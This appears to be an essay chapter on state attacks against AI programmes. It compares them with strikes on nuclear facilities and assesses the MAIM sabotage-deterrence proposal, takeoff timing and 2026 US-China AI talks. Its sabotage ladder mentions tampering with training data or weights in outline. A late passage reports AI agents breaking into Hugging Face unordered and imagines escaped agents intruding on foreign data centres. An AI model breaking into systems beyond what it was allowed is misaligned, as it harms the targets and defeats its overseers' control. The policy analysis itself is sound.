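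Most attacks on nuclear programs happened in wars already under way. The Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy water plant in Norway that Germany needed for its nuclear research, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Counting each operation separately, there were 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, but Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two in peacetime, both by Israel.

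More often, states considered an attack but didn't carry it out. Fuhrmann writes that Egypt considered attacking Israel's reactor in 1967, India and Pakistan considered attacking each other, the Soviet Union proposed a joint strike on South Africa, and the United States came close to bombing North Korea in 1994. Together with America's plans for China, that makes six abandoned attacks, compared with two peacetime raids. The true ratio of abandoned attacks to raids is probably higher, since governments can hide a plan more easily than an attack.

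In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied, because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel and its facilities were too scattered for an attack to work well. Israel attacked in 2025, after the two countries had exchanged direct fire in April and October 2024. The forecast was wrong, but those exchanges partly support the theory behind it, that states are more likely to attack rivals they have already fought. The scattered facilities limited what the attack achieved but did not prevent it.

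If the same pattern applied to AI, the United States would be a more likely attacker than China. The two countries fought in Korea, their interests diverge, and China is undemocratic, as was every country without the bomb whose nuclear facilities came under attack. That fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop another country from getting one. The study *Unfair fights* finds that preventive conflict is more likely if the rising country starts out much weaker. The United States and China are much closer in strength than Israel and Syria were, which is a reason to expect restraint.

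### Where AI differs from the bomb

The biggest gap in this comparison is that both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann mentions four cases in which the target already had them, and one ended in an attack. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's reactor at Dimona and missed by a long way. Libya had hoped to bomb the same reactor ten years earlier but found no partner. The other two cases are closer to a contest between America and China. Some Americans called for attacks on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered hitting Chinese facilities during border fighting in 1969. Neither attack took place, which is encouraging, but two cases are too few to support much of a conclusion. If each had a 50% chance of ending in an attack, we'd still see no attacks one time in four. Iraq's attack also shows that a nuclear arsenal doesn't always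 deter an attack on nuclear facilities.

A rival's superintelligence may also be a greater threat than a rival's bomb. A new nuclear power mostly gains the ability to deter others, and its rivals keep their own deterrent. America lost some freedom of action when China got the bomb, but it remained far stronger. Leaders who thought superintelligence would let a rival disarm them would have a much stronger motive to attack than Kennedy did, even if they were wrong.

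An attack on an AI programme would be harder to plan well than one on a nuclear programme. Malin lists having few targets and confidence in the intelligence among the things that help such attacks succeed. A satellite picture of a data centre won't show that a breakthrough has just made half of its chips unnecessary. AI also has no equivalent of a nuclear test, which makes it clear to everybody that a programme has succeeded. American analysts misread China's nuclear programme even though enrichment plants and test towers are fairly distinctive. A government that had to judge an AI project from its electricity use and some stolen emails could easily make worse mistakes.

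A successful attack on an AI project might also destroy less of what matters. Israel could destroy most of Syria's nuclear programme by bombing one building, but an AI company can keep copies of a trained model in several countries and move them over a network before an attack. Iraq's scientists survived the Osirak raid and went back to work, but they still had to make the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, which takes years, whereas a surviving copy of a model needs only chips to run on.

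The best counterargument is that a state could attack its rival's supply of chips. Only a few factories make the most advanced ones, and replacing a factory takes years, so destroying enough of them could slow a rival for as long as Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor was meant to slow Iraq. But most of those factories are in Taiwan, and both America and China depend on them. An attacker would damage its own programme too, and would start a far larger war than Israel did.

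The attacks that most delayed a nuclear programme came early, before the target was close to a bomb, when they were also hardest to justify. For AI, that would mean attacking based on a forecast, before anyone had automated AI research. Waiting for clearer evidence would make the attack easier to defend in public, but by then the rival might have copied its best model to places nobody could find.

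## The proposal to deter a race by threatening sabotage

If governments might attack a rival's AI programme anyway, they could perhaps use the threat of an attack to prevent the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes this and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence first can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If every state knows this, ideally none of them tries.

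The name MAIM echoes mutually assured destruction, in which nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state would instead disable its rival's AI before it was finished. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja compare such sabotage with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison has become less encouraging since the larger war against Iran in 2026.

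### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible attacks as a ladder:

1. **Espionage.** Spies and hackers find out how far the rival has got and what to target.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders tamper with training data or with a model's weights, or hackers quietly spoil a training run so that the finished model disappoints.
3. **Overt cyberattacks.** Hackers disable a data centre's cooling system or the power plants that supply it.
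4. **Strikes on data centres.** The attacker uses missiles or other physical weapons, which the three authors think would probably be unnecessary.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens or hits targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A state would start near the bottom and move up only if the rival kept going, which would give the rival several chances to stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the great powers already live under MAIM, because they have strong reasons to stop a rival's bid for dominance and AI projects are easy to sabotage. Their advice for keeping this situation stable is that governments should say which projects would provoke them and get better at disabling AI by hacking, so that they don't have to use missiles. Governments should also build data centres far from cities, let rivals inspect them, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that it looks like preparation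 for a race.

Whether the advice is good depends on whether the description is accurate. If China would sabotage an American project anyway, putting the data centres in remote places could save many lives. If China wouldn't, a country that left its data centres easy to attack would only weaken itself. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that the original paper blurs the description and the advice, and a commenter who defended the paper agreed that it could have been clearer.

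### Whether there is enough time

Sabotage can only stop a takeoff that is still going on. For the threat to work, a simple condition has to hold:

time to detect + time to decide + time to sabotage < time left in the takeoff

Two cases with invented numbers illustrate how much this depends on speed. Suppose a government needs two months to notice that a rival has automated AI research, one month to decide on sabotage, and one month to carry it out.

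If the takeoff lasts two months, the government notices only as it is ending. To act in time, it would have to prepare beforehand. With spies inside the company, it might notice in two weeks. With standing orders from its leaders and malware already hidden in the data centres, it might decide and attack in another two weeks. That leaves a month, which is enough for one attempt but not for escalating step by step. A government in this position would be tempted to skip the milder steps, or to attack before it was sure that the takeoff had begun.

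If the takeoff lasts eighteen months, the same government carries out its first covert sabotage after four months, without any special preparation. Suppose that after each attack it waits two months to see whether the rival stops, then takes a month to decide on the next step and a month to carry it out. It launches an overt cyberattack in month 8 and strikes the data centres in month 12. The rival has had two chances to back down before the strike, and six months of the takeoff remain.

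But a takeoff that starts gradually is harder to notice. If detection takes ten months, the covert sabotage comes in month 12, the cyberattack in month 16, and the strike in month 20, two months too late. Ten months is a reasonable guess for an outsider, since even from inside Anthropic, METR needed eleven weeks to detect that the pace had nearly doubled.

Sabotage also achieves less as the takeoff goes on. If software has become a hundred times as efficient, a company that loses 90% of its chips can still do ten times as much as it could at the start with all of them.

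Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from fully automated research to superintelligence at "months to years", which they think gives rivals plenty of time. The models and forecasts discussed earlier mostly agree about the duration. However, "months" covers both illustrative cases, and in the two-month case MAIM fails unless the saboteur has everything ready. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treats an even faster takeoff as plausible and points out that a government that waits for fully automated research is reacting about as late as it could.

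### Delaney's three claims

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated how likely MAIM is to happen. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), he assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and that China would do the sabotage. He then reduces the argument to three claims and gives a probability for each:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70%).
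- If it expects this, China will sabotage American AI development and delay it by at least six months (60%).
- If China does so, the United States will back down and not risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%. Delaney describes the claims as largely independent, but the calculation doesn't depend on that, because his second and third figures are already conditional on the earlier claims.

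His numbers also imply how the other 75% divides up:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but doesn't sabotage American AI | 28% |
| China sabotages American AI, and the United States carries on | 17% |
| China sabotages American AI, and the United States backs down | 25% |

The 17% is the most worrying figure for the risk of war. It isn't a probability of war, because the United States might repair the damage and continue, particularly if it couldn't prove who was responsible. Sabotage could also escalate before the United States backed down. All the percentages are one researcher's judgement, but anyone who roughly shares them should think MAIM would lead to a dangerous confrontation about two-thirds as often as to a settlement.

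**Would China notice and believe?** Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely, since it has capable spies and American companies have weak security. Understanding what the technology would do is harder. Influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might concentrate on other designs and be taken by surprise. Even with perfect information about a model, Chinese leaders might not foresee how it would affect their military position. They might also reasonably conclude that their nuclear deterrent would survive.

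Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology, and that Chinese analysts are surely as alert to AI as American ones. The evidence so far is mixed. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). By May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments, which supports Delaney's expectation that China will become more aware of what AI can do. But the alarm was about hacking, so it does not show that either government believes superintelligence would end its independence.

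**Would China act?** China's main reason to act would be that it couldn't rely on American promises of restraint (the commitment problem). Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any new AI without this safeguard, though he doubts that it would restrict itself so much. He also notes that crushing China might not be worth it for the United States, even if success were certain.

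China has several reasons to hold back. It may fear American retaliation, or hope to keep up by copying American models. Attacking a rival's civilian data centres with missiles is also far outside what governments now consider normal, so China would have to rethink its foreign policy quickly. Delaney thinks that rethink would be easier if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. He adds that Russia might have a stronger motive than China, because it can't compete in AI any other way.

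**Would the United States back down?** Most Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about global dominance, so Delaney thinks a settlement would suit them. It would be easier to accept if China limited its own AI too. But American hawks might call any concession weak, and officials might think China was bluffing, because it has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

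### What could go wrong

Critics of MAIM often object first that the threshold for sabotage is unclear, because AI research becomes automated gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is easy to recognise. Wildeford and Delaney worry that the leader could keep taking steps too small to justify an attack. According to Anthropic, for example, Claude came to lead about a quarter of the company's research within six months. It would be hard to say when in that period a rival should have acted.

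Hendrycks and Khoja name a threshold: a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. They add that a threshold doesn't have to be exact to deter. No rival has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly which attacks it would answer with nuclear weapons. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody knows exactly what would make NATO shoot one down, but Russia is more careful than it would be if NATO never fired.

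The power grid example also counts against MAIM. If fear of American retaliation keeps China from attacking the grid, it may also keep China from attacking the power plants that supply data centres. Wildeford and Delaney make a related point about the 2018 American nuclear policy, which allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that even a clear threshold is useless if nobody can see whether a country has crossed it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would make rivals accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. He would prefer to set the threshold earlier, when a country makes advanced chips or concentrates them in large data centres, since other countries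 can monitor both. That would also help with the timing condition, because a chip factory takes years to build. But governments would then have to threaten each other over what companies now do as ordinary business.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to an earlier one if hackers spoil a run. Wildeford and Delaney add that a company could spread its training over many sites or hide it underground. Abecassis estimates that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed progress but never stopped it.

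Hendrycks and Khoja answer that modern data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and that a state could block the supply of AI chips for months or years. Building defences would also take time and money that the leader needs for research. This is a good reply for the next few years, but it becomes weaker if better software lets a much smaller data centre do the same work, as it would in a software explosion.

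MAIM faces a different problem if China can steal the weights of each American model soon after training, because the United States then never gets far ahead and China has no need for sabotage. The commenter who defended *Superintelligence Strategy* counts theft as a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap. Theft is also much less provocative than a missile strike. But China has fewer chips than the United States, so it might still fall behind even with identical models.

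In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as it would if rivals destroyed the project. If so, the leader may as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still push the leader towards slower and safer methods, and force it to spend heavily on defences. I think Delaney has the better answer, which is that China could give the United States a reason to stop by offering to limit its own AI in return.

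The most serious danger is that sabotage leads to war. Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance as the act of aggression and sabotage as self-defence, while Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". The two governments would probably disagree in the same way, each thinking the other had started it. The danger would be much greater if the sabotage were carried out with missiles. Delaney notes that China doesn't seem able to launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. American officers might have less than half an hour to decide whether the warheads were nuclear.

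Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself, and that without agreed steps and thresholds, frightened governments would attack earlier and more blindly. They are right that abandoning MAIM wouldn't end a rival's fear. But their advice could add to the risk, because a government that had planned, practised and publicly justified sabotage would find it easier to carry it out.

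Some researchers at RAND would rather make attacks less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that it can keep advancing without an all-out race. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice to keep AI projects vulnerable. Resilience makes a pointless attack less likely if China's fear of American superintelligence is mistaken, but if the fear is justified, China would lose its milder options and might choose a larger attack.

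### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began talking about the dangers of AI in 2023. In November 2024 they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks, but officials began to explore an emergency channel in spring 2026, after Mythos appeared.

On 25 September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November. Trump had set modest expectations before the summit. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes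 him as saying that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is".

The channel is meant for accidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, expects it to cover cases such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as one the two countries were establishing, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

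Even a channel for reporting accidents could make MAIM less dangerous. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody had ordered the attack. If escaped agents did the same to a Chinese data centre while China was expecting American sabotage, its leaders could easily mistake the accident for the first American attack. A quick American warning might prevent that mistake if China believed it.

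Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement was not in any written statement. If both countries keep to it, neither will let an AI start a sabotage campaign by itself, but both will be limited to making decisions at the speed of human thought.

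None of these announcements covers what either country would do if the other came close to superintelligence. On 28 September, three days after the White House announcement, Chan and colleagues called on governments to clarify how deterrence would apply around an intelligence explosion, so that nobody escalates unexpectedly. They also want international agreements that could slow progress if necessary, with ways to check compliance ready in advance. They don't say where the threshold for sabotage should be.

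Talks would be too slow if they began after the takeoff did. The United States and China took about a year to go from their first high-level discussion of AI to the agreement on nuclear command. This year they took about four months to go from exploring an emergency channel to announcing one, and the channel still wasn't finished two months later. At that pace, they wouldn't have reached the announcement in the illustrative two-month takeoff. Eighteen months would be enough for this much progress, but probably not for a treaty with inspections.

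Arrangements that governments make beforehand don't use up any of that time. Once a hotline exists, a warning takes minutes, and a government that already knows its rival's threshold doesn't have to guess at it during a crisis. But the two governments may have little interest in going further. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve given their relations. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

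Checking that a project has stopped is likely to take the longest. Suppose the United States detects a takeoff in China, threatens sabotage, and hears over the hotline that the project has stopped. Without inspectors or monitoring equipment already in place, the United States would have to decide within weeks whether to believe the claim.
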